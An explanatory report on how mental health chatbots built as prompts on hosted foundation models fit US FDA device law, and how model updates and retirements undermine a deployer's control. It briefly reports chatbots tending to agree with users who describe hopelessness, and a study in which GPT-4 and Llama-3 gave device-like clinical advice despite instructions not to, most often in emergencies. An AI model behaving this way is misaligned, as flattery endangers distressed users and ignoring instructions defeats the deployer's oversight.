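# Regulating mental health chatbots built as prompts on top of changing foundation models

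## How these chatbots are built and who controls each part

A mental health chatbot is a computer program that talks with people about their mood, worries or symptoms. It might teach a breathing exercise, explain what a panic attack is, or guide the user through part of a psychological treatment. Such programs are older than modern AI. ELIZA imitated conversation in the 1960s with prewritten scripts. Early versions of the apps Woebot and Wysa still ran mostly on scripts and decision trees (Boit and Patil, *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*, 2025). A company that built a chatbot this way wrote every sentence a user might read and could check each one.

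Many newer chatbots instead get their replies from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many different products use. One company, the model developer (OpenAI, for instance), trains the model, runs it on its own servers and updates it. Another company, the deployer, writes instructions for the model in ordinary language, perhaps adds a filter or two, and offers the chatbot to the public under its own name, possibly without ever having modified the model itself.

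Use is growing, especially among young people. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reported in a *Science & Tech Spotlight* that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. This matches the nationally representative survey in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), in which 19.2% of 1,009 respondents said they had done so, according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026). An earlier study put the share at about one in eight, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* puts the share of adults at 22%. Chatbot use of any sort is much more common, at about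 half of American adults and 64% of teenagers in a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). The youth survey did not separate therapy apps from general assistants such as ChatGPT, so these numbers show the size of the demand but not how much of it goes to purpose-built products.

In an invented example, an app offers adults with low mood exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on the links between thoughts, behaviour and mood. Its deployer has not trained any models. It uses a hosted model, which it requests by its general name, and has written a 2,000-word system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It has also added a crisis detector that looks for signs of suicide risk. Forty thousand people use the app each week.

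### What happens to one message

Suppose a user of the invented app writes that she has stopped seeing her friends and cannot see the point of anything. Her message goes first to the crisis detector. Boit and Patil's proposed design also puts risk detection before the model. A detector can range from a list of words to a second AI model. If it flags a message, the app can show a helpline number without calling the foundation model. This message is ambiguous, and the detector passes it to the model.

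The app then assembles a request. The model retains nothing from one message to the next, and OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless". The app therefore resends the earlier conversation or points to a copy that OpenAI has stored. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days unless the deployer switches storage off. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to responses the deployer attaches to a stored conversation.

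The system prompt is sent in the same request. It might name the therapy to follow, set the tone and reading level, and forbid advice about medication. OpenAI's reference for programmers ranks instructions from the system or the developer above those of the user, which is why a user normally cannot get a CBT app to give tax advice. But models learn this ranking in training, so how firmly a chatbot keeps to its system prompt depends partly on the model. A new release can follow the same prompt more loosely or more literally.

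Some apps also retrieve text from a library of approved material, such as CBT worksheets, and add the best-matching passages to the request so that the model can draw on them. The invented app does not do this.

The hosted model then writes a reply, and the model developer's safety checks may intervene. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several. Since June 2026, deployers have been able to request moderation scores for both the user's message and the reply, and to see on a dashboard which requests OpenAI has blocked. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, added a monitor that can stop a conversation for review. OpenAI designed it for agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, so it may never affect a CBT app. Ordinary blocking can affect one, and a person in distress gets an error message if the deployer has not planned for it.

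Last, the deployer may check the reply before showing it. Boit and Patil call for an "ethical filter" at this point, along with therapists who review how the system performs. They have not yet tested their conceptual framework against a simpler chatbot. The invented app has no ethical filter, so it shows the user whatever the model wrote.

| Part | Who can see it | Who can change it | Does the other company hear of a change? |
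|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis detector, reply filter | Deployer | Deployer | No |
| System prompt | Deployer; the text also passes through the model developer's servers | Deployer | No notice; the new text arrives with the next request |
| Conversation history | User and deployer; the model developer holds a copy if storage is on | Deployer chooses what to send; model developer sets the storage defaults | The model developer publishes new defaults |
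| Retrieved text | Deployer; selected passages reach the model developer | Deployer | No |
| Hosted model | Model developer; the deployer sees only its output | Model developer | Changelog for updates, email for retirement |
| Model developer's filters | Model developer; the deployer sees scores and blocked requests | Model developer | Changelog for new features; otherwise the deployer infers it from what gets blocked |

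The parts listed in the table are less separate in practice. A deployer that builds its crisis detector on OpenAI's moderation scores depends on a model called omni-moderation-latest. The name suggests that it refers to the newest release, so the detector, like the foundation model, can change without the deployer changing it. Control over flattery is also divided. Chatbots tend to agree with the user, which is dangerous when the user is describing hopelessness, and GAO notes that there is no universal way to turn this off. It lists system prompts and reward signals among the settings that companies can adjust. The deployer writes the system prompt, but only the model developer can adjust the reward signals, because they are part of training.

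Users see the least of how these chatbots work. Woebot's makers had written most of its lines themselves, but *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) found that they disclosed only a partial account of how it produced its replies and no statistics on accuracy. It also found crucial information buried deep in the company's material.

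### How the model changes underneath the app

OpenAI sells access to a model under the name chat-latest, which points to a recent version of the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced the name on 28 May 2026 and moved it to newer versions on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Each time, it recommended other models for finished products. If a deployer had used chat-latest anyway and begun an eight-week study of its chatbot in June or July, the model would have changed before the study ended.

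Some of these changes affect how a model writes more than what it can do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a 28 May update to GPT-5.5 Instant, both in ChatGPT and for deployers. The update made replies more natural in everyday conversation and reduced long or heavily bulleted ones, but the model's name did not change. These changes in style are minor for a shopping assistant, but in an app for low mood, tone and pacing are part of the treatment. Nobody can tell from the release note whether they helped or hurt. If the update made the invented app worse for one user in a thousand, about 40 people a week would be affected.

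Requesting a model by a more specific name gives more stability, but the model's behaviour can still change. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they read images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Text-only apps were probably unaffected, but the models had changed under the same names, without any change to customers' code. Requesting a pinned version, which is a dated release, further reduces the risk of such changes.

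Model developers can also change the service around the model. On 29 May OpenAI changed a default so that, for most customers, its servers keep cached prompts for 24 hours instead of holding them only in working memory. This matters for apps whose prompts contain people's accounts of their despair. In June OpenAI announced that it would discontinue its reusable prompt objects and its platform for running evaluations, so deployers that kept their system prompts or tests there have to move them.

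How much warning a deployer gets depends on the kind of change. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations* policy, the company emails customers who are actively using a model before retiring it. It gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised ones such as chat variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a shorter period. These notice periods apply to retirements, not updates, which OpenAI lists in a changelog that deployers have to check themselves.

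### Prompted, fine-tuned and self-hosted designs

The invented app is a prompt-only product. Prompting guides a finished model with text placed around the user's message and does not change the model's internal parameters. It is cheap and quick because it needs no training data, and the deployer can rewrite the whole product in an afternoon.

A deployer can also fine-tune the model, which means changing its parameters by continuing its training on the deployer's own examples, such as dialogues written by therapists. This takes annotated data and more computing. Therabot, the chatbot that Dartmouth researchers tested in a randomised trial, relied on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gives the deployer more control over the chatbot's behaviour, but if the model developer hosts the fine-tuned model, the deployer does not control how long it stays available. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists customers'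 fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and of a dated release of o4-mini for shutdown in 2026. When the base model is shut down, the deployer loses its fine-tuned version and the value of any testing done on it.

Third, the deployer can run the model itself, having either trained it or downloaded one whose parameters are public. The model then changes only when the deployer changes it, and the deployer has to build and maintain its own filters. Downloading a model gives the deployer control over updates but little knowledge of what is inside. MedTech Dive points out in its coverage of FDA's plans that building on a third party's model can leave both the device maker and the regulator unsure how that model works. Only a company that trained its own model from scratch avoids this problem, and few app makers could afford to do that.

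Marketing language makes these designs hard to tell apart. GAO reports that, according to their developers, purpose-built chatbots are "trained on mental health data and therapeutic techniques". A company could loosely describe either a fine-tuned model or a prompt that mentions CBT this way. A regulator would want to know whether anyone changed the model's parameters and whose servers hold them.

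### Device law and the part that will not hold still

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The statutory definition of a device includes articles intended to diagnose a disease or condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Whether a product meets this definition depends on its intended use, which is the purpose for which those legally responsible for its labelling offer it. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that the agency infers this purpose from their claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease is not a device, and many developers of mental health apps try to position their products at this boundary.

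The manufacturer, which for a chatbot is usually the deployer, carries the legal duties. These duties increase with the device's class, from Class I (low risk) to Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most Class I devices need no review before sale. For other devices, the manufacturer generally makes one of three marketing submissions. In a 510(k) notification, it argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. In a De Novo request, it asks FDA to classify a new kind of device that has low to moderate risk and no predicate. In an application for premarket approval, which is for high-risk devices, it must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

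FDA has not authorised a mental health chatbot through any of these routes. According to its *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), by November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI. A year later, GAO found that FDA had still authorised no chatbot for mental health care. Two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review but does not guarantee authorisation.

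This system suits a product that its manufacturer can describe, freeze and test. In its 2024 paper, the FDA acknowledged that foundation models generally have no medical intended use and that the companies adapting them usually did not develop them. Because the duties depend on intended use, they fall on the deployer, which has the medical purpose, and not on the developer, which knows what changed in the model.

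FDA has faced a milder form of this problem with off-the-shelf software, such as an operating system inside a patient monitor. Its guidance warns that a manufacturer using such software "generally gives up software life cycle control" yet stays responsible for the device. But a manufacturer that installs an operating system has a copy and can often put off an update, while a deployer calling a hosted model has no copy. FDA also distinguishes locked models from unlocked ones, which go on learning, and said in 2024 that it had never authorised an unlocked AI device. That distinction does not quite fit these chatbots either. OpenAI does not train on deployers' data without their explicit consent, so the invented app's users are not by default teaching the model anything. Each release may be fixed, but the product still changes when the general name starts to point to the next one.

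FDA returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it expressly distinguishes from guidance. Comments closed on 19 October. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) summarises FDA's concern that a third party's model may shape what a device refuses to discuss and how its versions work, while the manufacturer may lack information about the model's training, limitations or updates. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA would still have the manufacturer evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it, and asks what contracts or technical controls could help manufacturers notice when the model changes.

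FDA has not yet decided what a manufacturer must do once it has noticed a change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the approaches under consideration range from documentation in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Documentation would require the invented app's deployer to run a test and add a file entry each time the general name pointed to a new model. The deployer could not comply with a prior authorisation requirement as the app now stands, because the new model would be answering users before the deployer had applied. Either duty would arise only if the app is a device, and Covington observes that the discussion paper does not help answer that question.

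## Deciding whether the chatbot is a medical device

Congress and FDA wrote most of the relevant law and policy with other products in mind, so the deployer of the invented app has to reason partly by analogy. The deployer starts with the statute's definition of a device and its exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software. Both depend on intended use, so the deployer then examines the evidence of the app's purpose. Even if the app is a device, FDA may have chosen not to enforce the rules against products of that kind.

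### The definition and the healthy-lifestyle exclusion

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines devices to include both products for disease and articles intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. Read alone, the second category could cover many sleep and relaxation apps.

In December 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. The act added section 520(o), which excludes healthy-lifestyle software only if it has no connection with disease. An app that coaches people to sleep better is therefore not a device, but it loses the exclusion if the company offers the same coaching, word for word, as a treatment for depression.

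The exclusion applies to individual software functions, not whole apps. In an older app, a mood diary and a questionnaire that scored depression were separate screens with separate code, so a lawyer could assess them one at a time. In a chatbot, the same model may suggest a walk in one reply and interpret a symptom in the next, all through one text box, so it is hard to say how many functions there are. This matters because a single function with a medical purpose can be enough to bring a product under FDA's authority, as Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) points out.

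### What counts as evidence of intended use

The regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, concerns the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. FDA infers that intent from claims, design and distribution, so a company's own account of what it intended is not decisive.

FDA looks beyond a company's own claims when deciding whether a product is a medical device. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a fitness band maker, about a feature that estimated blood pressure and displayed it on a colour-coded gauge. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, FDA considered blood pressure estimation inherently diagnostic and held that the feature's function and context established a medical use even without explicit disease claims. Another law firm, Mintz, drew a similar lesson in *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* (2025).

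The WHOOP case is a weaker precedent than it first looked. FDA relaxed its policy on such features less than six months later, and Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, reported in June that the agency had dropped the matter. In its closing letter, reproduced in SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, FDA cited both the new policy and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling. FDA ended the case by promising not to enforce the device rules against the modified feature.

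Disclaimers carry limited weight for the same reason. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it stated that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In the Petrie-Flom Center article, student fellow Quincy Martin and law student Alex Peile argue that FDA may look past this statement to how customers use the product. They add that releasing it without safeguards against diagnostic use is a design choice. FDA has not gone that far. People ask every general chatbot about their symptoms, so if failing to prevent a use amounted to intending it, nearly all of these chatbots would be devices.

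In 2021, FDA amended the regulation so that a company's knowledge that health care providers are using an authorised device for another purpose does not, on its own, prove that the company intends that purpose. This change does not help the invented app, which has no authorisation and is used by members of the public.

The system prompt may be the most revealing evidence of what a prompt-only chatbot is designed to do, since a regulator can read it. If the invented app's 2,000-word prompt instructs the model to take each user through a course of CBT for depression, an advertisement about everyday stress will do little to show that the app is not a medical device. A prompt that forbids the model to name disorders would help the deployer's case, although a regulator would also want to know whether the model follows it.

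### FDA's own examples

An FDA official gave three examples of mental health apps, in order of increasing risk, at the November 2025 meeting of the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025) classes an app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress as not a device. An app that offers patients diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day", a coping technique to use when their anxiety rises, falls under enforcement discretion. FDA reviews an app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment.

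The motivational app and the coping-skills app might look almost identical on a phone, but device law does not cover the motivational app. The coping-skills app may well be a device, and FDA has only stated that it does not, at this time, intend to enforce the requirements. FDA could start enforcing them without new legislation. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) gives software that offers education, reminders or motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction as another example of enforcement discretion.

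These examples all describe an app by the kind of content it delivers, which a company could write and check in advance. A chatbot running on a foundation model might deliver a skill of the day and then discuss the user's marriage for forty minutes. The deployer can rely on FDA's example for the skill, but it hardly covers the conversation that follows.

### The general wellness policy after January 2026

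FDA gives its fullest account of the boundary between wellness products and medical devices in *General Wellness* (2026), the guidance that replaced a 2019 version on 6 January. FDA does not intend to examine whether a product is a device if it meets two conditions: it is intended only for general wellness use, and it presents a low risk to the safety of users and other people.

Companies may make wellness claims about subjects such as stress management, sleep, self-esteem or mental acuity if the claims mention no disease. They may also mention a chronic condition, but only to claim that a healthy lifestyle choice "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it. The link between the choice and the condition has to be generally accepted, for example in peer-reviewed publications. FDA accepts, for example, a claim that software that tracks sleep, work and exercise may,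 as part of a healthy lifestyle, help a person live well with anxiety. A claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" is not a general wellness claim.

The revision changed little of this. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA kept the two-part test and expressly extended the policy, on certain conditions, to wearables that estimate values such as blood pressure. A text chatbot takes no such measurements, so the extension does not directly benefit it.

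However, one passage of the revised guidance could hurt it. FDA denies general wellness status to products whose "labeling, advertising, user interface, or functionality" includes references to specific diseases, treatment guidance meant to direct medical management, or prompts that recommend specific clinical action. The passage appears in the middle of the discussion of sensors, and applying it to every product would contradict FDA's own example of software for living well with anxiety, which refers to a specific condition. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns that the revision brings "a few ambiguities", and this looks like one of them. It makes more sense to read the list as covering products that report bodily measurements. But the sentence refers to "products" without qualification, so a cautious deployer would test its chatbot against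 the list anyway.

The crisis detector raises a similar difficulty. FDA lets a wellness product suggest that a professional evaluation may be helpful, provided the message does not name a condition, call the user's result abnormal or recommend treatment. The product also must not provide ongoing alerts or monitoring to manage a condition. A detector that checks every message for signs of suicide risk and shows a helpline when it finds them does not fit these terms well, though FDA wrote them for readings outside a wellness range. It would be perverse if a deployer could strengthen its claim to wellness status by removing the detector.

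Whether a chatbot is low risk is even harder to decide. A product is not low risk if it is invasive, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls. FDA's examples of the last category are physical hazards, including sunlamps, skin lasers and electrical stimulation of the nervous system. A company can therefore argue that a chatbot is low risk because it only produces text. But FDA also recommends asking whether it actively regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate computerised behavioural therapy. None of the nine worked examples in the guidance is a conversational product.

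### Enforcement discretion in the pandemic and in Medicare

FDA has relaxed the rules for psychiatric software before. In April 2020, when many patients could not see a clinician in person, it announced that it would not enforce several requirements, including 510(k) notification, against digital devices for treating psychiatric disorders if they created no undue risk. The policy continued for a 180-day transition period after the public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023. To keep selling such a device after 7 November 2023, a company had to have made any marketing submission the ordinary rules required. Few of these products used foundation models by then, so the episode offers little evidence about the safety of those that do. But it shows that a company relying on enforcement discretion can lose that protection on a date FDA chooses.

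The current version is narrower. In the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, FDA offers enforcement discretion to selected devices for use in ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards providers for improving the health of people with chronic conditions. According to FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the agency will not enforce certain requirements, such as premarket authorisation, while companies collect and report data on how the devices perform. Manatt's *FDA Launches TEMPO Pilot to Advance Digital Health Under CMMI's ACCESS Model* reports room for ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, including behavioural health. The devices must be for outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision, and patients must give enhanced consent.

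In August 2026 FDA selected Limbic, a London company, for the pilot. Its service, Unpacked, gives Medicare patients CBT for depression or anxiety through telephone calls with an AI voice agent. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes scheduled 20-minute sessions. Clinicians review the content of the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told the outlet that the company had submitted more than 100 pages of documentation, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies. City AM gave 27 August as the start of the rollout.

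FDA also chose SonderMind, whose smartphone app supplements therapy or medication for adults with depression or anxiety. MedTech Dive reports that the app is contraindicated for people experiencing suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. The pilot had four participants in late August, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* identified Limbic and Cadence as the two using generative AI. Cadence makes a tool for managing blood pressure.

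Selection for the pilot is not authorisation, so it is consistent with GAO's finding in November that FDA had authorised no mental health chatbot. FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses the pilot covers. FDA's enforcement discretion for Limbic applies only within the Medicare model, so it does not permit the company to sell Unpacked to the general public.

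To join the pilot, a company has to accept that its product is a device and that it treats a disorder, which wellness companies usually try to avoid. In return, it gets time to gather evidence. The invented app could not join as it stands because it has no clinician and nobody checks whether a new user is in a manic episode before the conversation starts.

### One app under three advertisements

The deployer can advertise the same code in several ways, and its legal position shifts each time.

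| Advertisement | Likely position | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Daily exercises to help you manage stress" | Healthy-lifestyle software, not a device | The system prompt or the conversations show that the app is for treating a disorder |
| "Practise your coping skills if you have been diagnosed with anxiety" | Possibly a device, but a candidate for enforcement discretion | The app does much more than supply a daily technique |
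| "CBT for your depression, with no waiting list" | A device that needs FDA's authorisation before sale | No exclusion or general policy of discretion fits |

The stress advertisement is the safest, but it does not describe the app very well, because the deployer built the app for adults with low mood and based its exercises on a treatment. "Low mood" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a bad fortnight or the main symptom of depression. A deployer that wants the app to remain a wellness product would have to change the system prompt as well as the advertisement, so that the app teaches stress management and avoids treating anyone.

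The deployer loses the statutory exclusion by running the anxiety advertisement, because the app now relates to a condition. The deployer could try to fit the claim within the general wellness policy by writing that relaxation exercises, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety. Or it could rely on the "Skill of the Day" example and limit the app to that kind of help. Neither option clearly covers open-ended conversation about a user's symptoms.

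The depression advertisement almost certainly makes the app a medical device. FDA's existing category for computerised behavioural therapy does not help the deployer, because it covers therapy that supplements a clinician's care, and this advertisement offers the app in place of a clinician. Some states also restrict claims to provide therapy, whether or not the product is legally a medical device.

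### When an upstream change makes the app diagnose

Suppose that the deployer picks the stress advertisement, rewrites the system prompt to match and instructs the model not to diagnose. Some weeks later, the model developer points the general name to a new release. Some users who describe hopelessness and weeks of bad sleep now get replies saying that they probably have major depression. Has the app's intended use changed, even though the deployer changed nothing?

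Neither FDA nor a court is known to have decided such a case. The deployer's best argument is that what counts under the regulation is the intent of whoever is responsible for the labelling, here the deployer, and an accident it hasn't noticed is poor evidence of its intent. But the regulation also allows a product's design and composition as evidence, and the model is a large part of the app. FDA also relied on function in the WHOOP case, although WHOOP had built its blood pressure gauge deliberately, while nobody at the deployer built a diagnostic feature.

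Much then depends on what the deployer knows. On the day of the update, it can fairly say that it did not intend the app to diagnose people. Once it learns from complaints or test results that the app is doing so, each further week of distribution looks more intentional. The most defensible answer is probably that intended use changes when the deployer learns of the new behaviour and keeps offering the app without correcting it. But a test based on actual knowledge alone would favour deployers that never look at their app's conversations, so FDA would have good reason to ask what the deployer ought to have known.

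The app could lose the benefit of the general wellness policy sooner than that, because the policy describes how FDA chooses to use its enforcement powers and does not bind the agency. If the app began giving diagnoses, FDA could decide that it was no longer low risk without first proving that anyone's intent had changed.

The app may have made an occasional diagnosis even before the update, because a foundation model can produce almost any text with some probability. If each of its 40,000 weekly users has one conversation, and the share containing a diagnosis rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the number of people who receive one rises from four a week to 400. FDA's guidance refers to what a product's functionality "includes", which makes sense for a gauge that is either on the screen or not. The guidance sets no threshold for how often a chatbot must make diagnoses before diagnosis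 counts as one of its functions.

A model may not follow an instruction not to diagnose. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 would act as clinical decision support devices, meaning software that guides decisions about a patient's care closely enough for FDA to regulate it. They gave the models a range of clinical scenarios and compared the answers with FDA's criteria for such software. Both models readily produced device-like support. The preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), reports that they did so despite instructions to stay within FDA's guidance. Penn LDI's summary of the work, in *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, notes that the models did this most often in simulated emergencies.

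The emergency result is the worrying one for a mental health app, because the deployer most needs the model to follow its instructions during a crisis. But the study does not give a failure rate for such an app. It simulated use by clinicians, tested no CBT chatbot, and used models that are now more than two years old. Newer models may be better or worse at following the same instruction.

Weissman and colleagues did not show that the two models were devices, because they classified output, while the statute defines a device by its intended use. Regulating by output alone would cover every general assistant that can discuss chest pain, while relying only on a company's claims would let it avoid regulation by wording its marketing carefully. FDA's evidence-based reading of intent falls between these approaches and works tolerably well when a company designs its product's behaviour. But with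 a hosted model, some of that behaviour comes from a supplier that has no medical purpose.

### The dispute over Ash and low-risk wellness

Speakers at the November 2025 advisory meeting directly addressed the boundary between wellness products and medical devices, although the committee had not met to settle it. The chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by limiting the discussion to devices intended for mental health conditions and excluding broadly available AI tools. Most of the arguments about wellness apps came from members of the public who had asked to speak.

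One of them was Thomas Hull, a clinical psychologist at Slingshot AI. The company makes Ash, a consumer app that its slides describe as being for "daily struggles like stress, relationships, and more". It also describes its model as a foundation model for psychology, so Ash is not just a prompt on another company's model, but it faces the same question about intended use. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Hull argued that people are turning to generative AI because they cannot get enough help elsewhere, and that well-designed models can benefit them at low risk. He said FDA's existing policies address the major risks of low-risk wellness tools, and asked the committee to affirm that generative AI products could stay in that category without overly prescriptive new rules. Hull disclosed that he receives a salary and holds equity in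 the company.

Diana Zuckerman, president of the non-profit National Center for Health Research, rejected the distinction his case depends on. She argued that wellness tools and mental health devices overlap, and that a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association had described the same grey area earlier in the day, saying that companies market products one way but people use them as mental health tools.

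John Torous, a member of the committee, asked Hull how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use and how it tells users about benefits and risks. Hull pointed to repeated disclosures, before and during use, that Ash cannot diagnose and that users must pair it with professional care. This answers the second question but does less to separate the two kinds of use, because a person can read the disclosure and still describe suicidal thoughts to the app.

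The disagreement is about whether risk depends on the product or on the user's state at the time. FDA's general wellness policy assumes it depends on the product, which is reasonable for a sunlamp because it emits the same radiation whoever lies under it. But a chatbot's reply about sleep could be harmless to one user and dangerous to another who is hiding a plan to end her life, so Zuckerman has the stronger argument on this point. That doesn't mean every wellness chatbot should go through device review, which could remove products that help many people with ordinary stress. Hull's position would be more persuasive if companies could show how often their users reach a crisis and how the app responds, though a change to the foundation model can alter that response overnight.

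FDA is not known to have taken enforcement action against any mental health chatbot as of December 2026. It has acted against other AI health software, as its *Warning Letter* (2025) to SeniorLife Technologies shows. FDA inspected the company in March 2025 and told it that August that its product, SeniorLife.AI, was a device because of its intended use. Makers of wellness chatbots therefore have no decided case about a product like theirs, and a deployer that concludes its app is not a device is relying on its own reading of FDA's policy.

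## Keeping control of a model someone else owns

The deployer of the invented app needs to know which model is currently answering users, whether or not the app is a device. It can leave its own system prompt and crisis detector unchanged indefinitely, but it can keep the same foundation model only for as long as the model developer offers it.

### Pinned versions and how long they last

The app requests its model by a general name, which the deployer can replace by changing one line of code. Google Cloud, which rents Google's models to customers, calls such a name an auto-updated alias and points it to each new stable version. In January 2026, Google pointed two "latest" names in the Gemini API, its other service for programmers, to preview models, which are early releases that Google may still change. A deployer that instead requests a dated name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, gets that release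 until OpenAI shuts it down.

Some newer model names, such as Anthropic's claude-opus-5-5 and Google's gemini-3.8-flash, carry no date, so the deployer has to check the documentation to learn whether the name refers to one fixed release. Microsoft makes the plainest commitment in Foundry, its cloud service for renting models. It keeps the weights (internal parameters) of a generally available model fixed and states that its security patches do not affect the output.

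A developer can pin a chatbot to one version of a hosted model only until the provider retires that version. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but it has not always done so. It gave users of GPT-5 the full period, from 11 June to 11 December 2026, but on 14 October it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only 92 days, until 14 January. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI cites neither for these two models in its list of retirements.

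The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to customers leaving GPT-5, and by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A deployer that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still switch to it, but it was no longer the replacement OpenAI recommended.

Anthropic promises less notice but says more about the minimum life of each model. According to its *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It gave between 60 and 62 days' notice for the seven publicly released models whose retirement it announced in the year to December 2026. In January 2025, it gave users of Claude 2 six months. For each active model, Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire the model, usually a year after release.

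Microsoft sets a retirement date when a model becomes generally available, normally 18 months ahead, and emails customers at least 60 days before that date. It grants no extensions and may retire a model early over security or compliance problems. Smaller hosts may give much less warning. DigitalOcean, for example, sends notice 14 days before retirement.

The same model can have different retirement dates on different services. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. Unlike OpenAI, it planned to keep customers' fine-tuned versions running for another year. In a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked why Google listed no shutdown date for that model on one of its services and 20 October on the other. A deployer therefore has to follow the dates set by the company it pays, which may not be the company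 that trained the model.

### When another model answers to the old name

A request for a retired model usually fails. Anthropic and Google Cloud return an error, and the app's user gets no reply unless the deployer has prepared one. The Gemini API increasingly redirects such requests to another model instead. On 8 October 2026 Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The API's release notes contain no earlier warning. A deployer that had requested 3.7 by name would have had its users switched to a different model that day.

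Google has since given notice of some such switches. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of Google's announcements, shows that Google gave 29 days' warning before it redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December. It gave 14 days' warning for Gemini 4 Argon, whose requests will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, when Argon will have been available for nine weeks. Google warns that Carbon can reason for longer before replying, so an app that stops waiting after a few seconds might show an error instead of an answer.

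Google Cloud customers had more time. The *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model on 16 November, more than five weeks after the Gemini API had started redirecting requests for that model.

Customers on Microsoft's standard deployments can let Microsoft upgrade them automatically or choose a setting called NoAutoUpgrade, under which the deployment stops working on the model's retirement date. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it moved customers on its regional Standard service to GPT-5.1. That service had not offered GPT-5.1 before, so customers could have tested it beforehand only on a different type of deployment.

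Automatic model replacement is convenient for a shop's chatbot, but an error is safer for the invented app, provided that the deployer has written something to show instead, such as a helpline number and a few exercises. An outage is obvious within minutes, whereas a substitute model that responds badly to users who express hopelessness could go unnoticed for weeks.

### What a pin leaves open

Even if a model never changes, its developer still controls the filters and account rules around it. Google Cloud monitors requests for abuse and can act against a customer's entire project, which for a small deployer may mean the whole app. Since 11 November 2026, it has let customers attach an anonymous identifier for each user so that it can trace a violation to one person. People tell a mental health app about self-harm and sometimes about violence, so its deployer has more reason than most to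 use this option.

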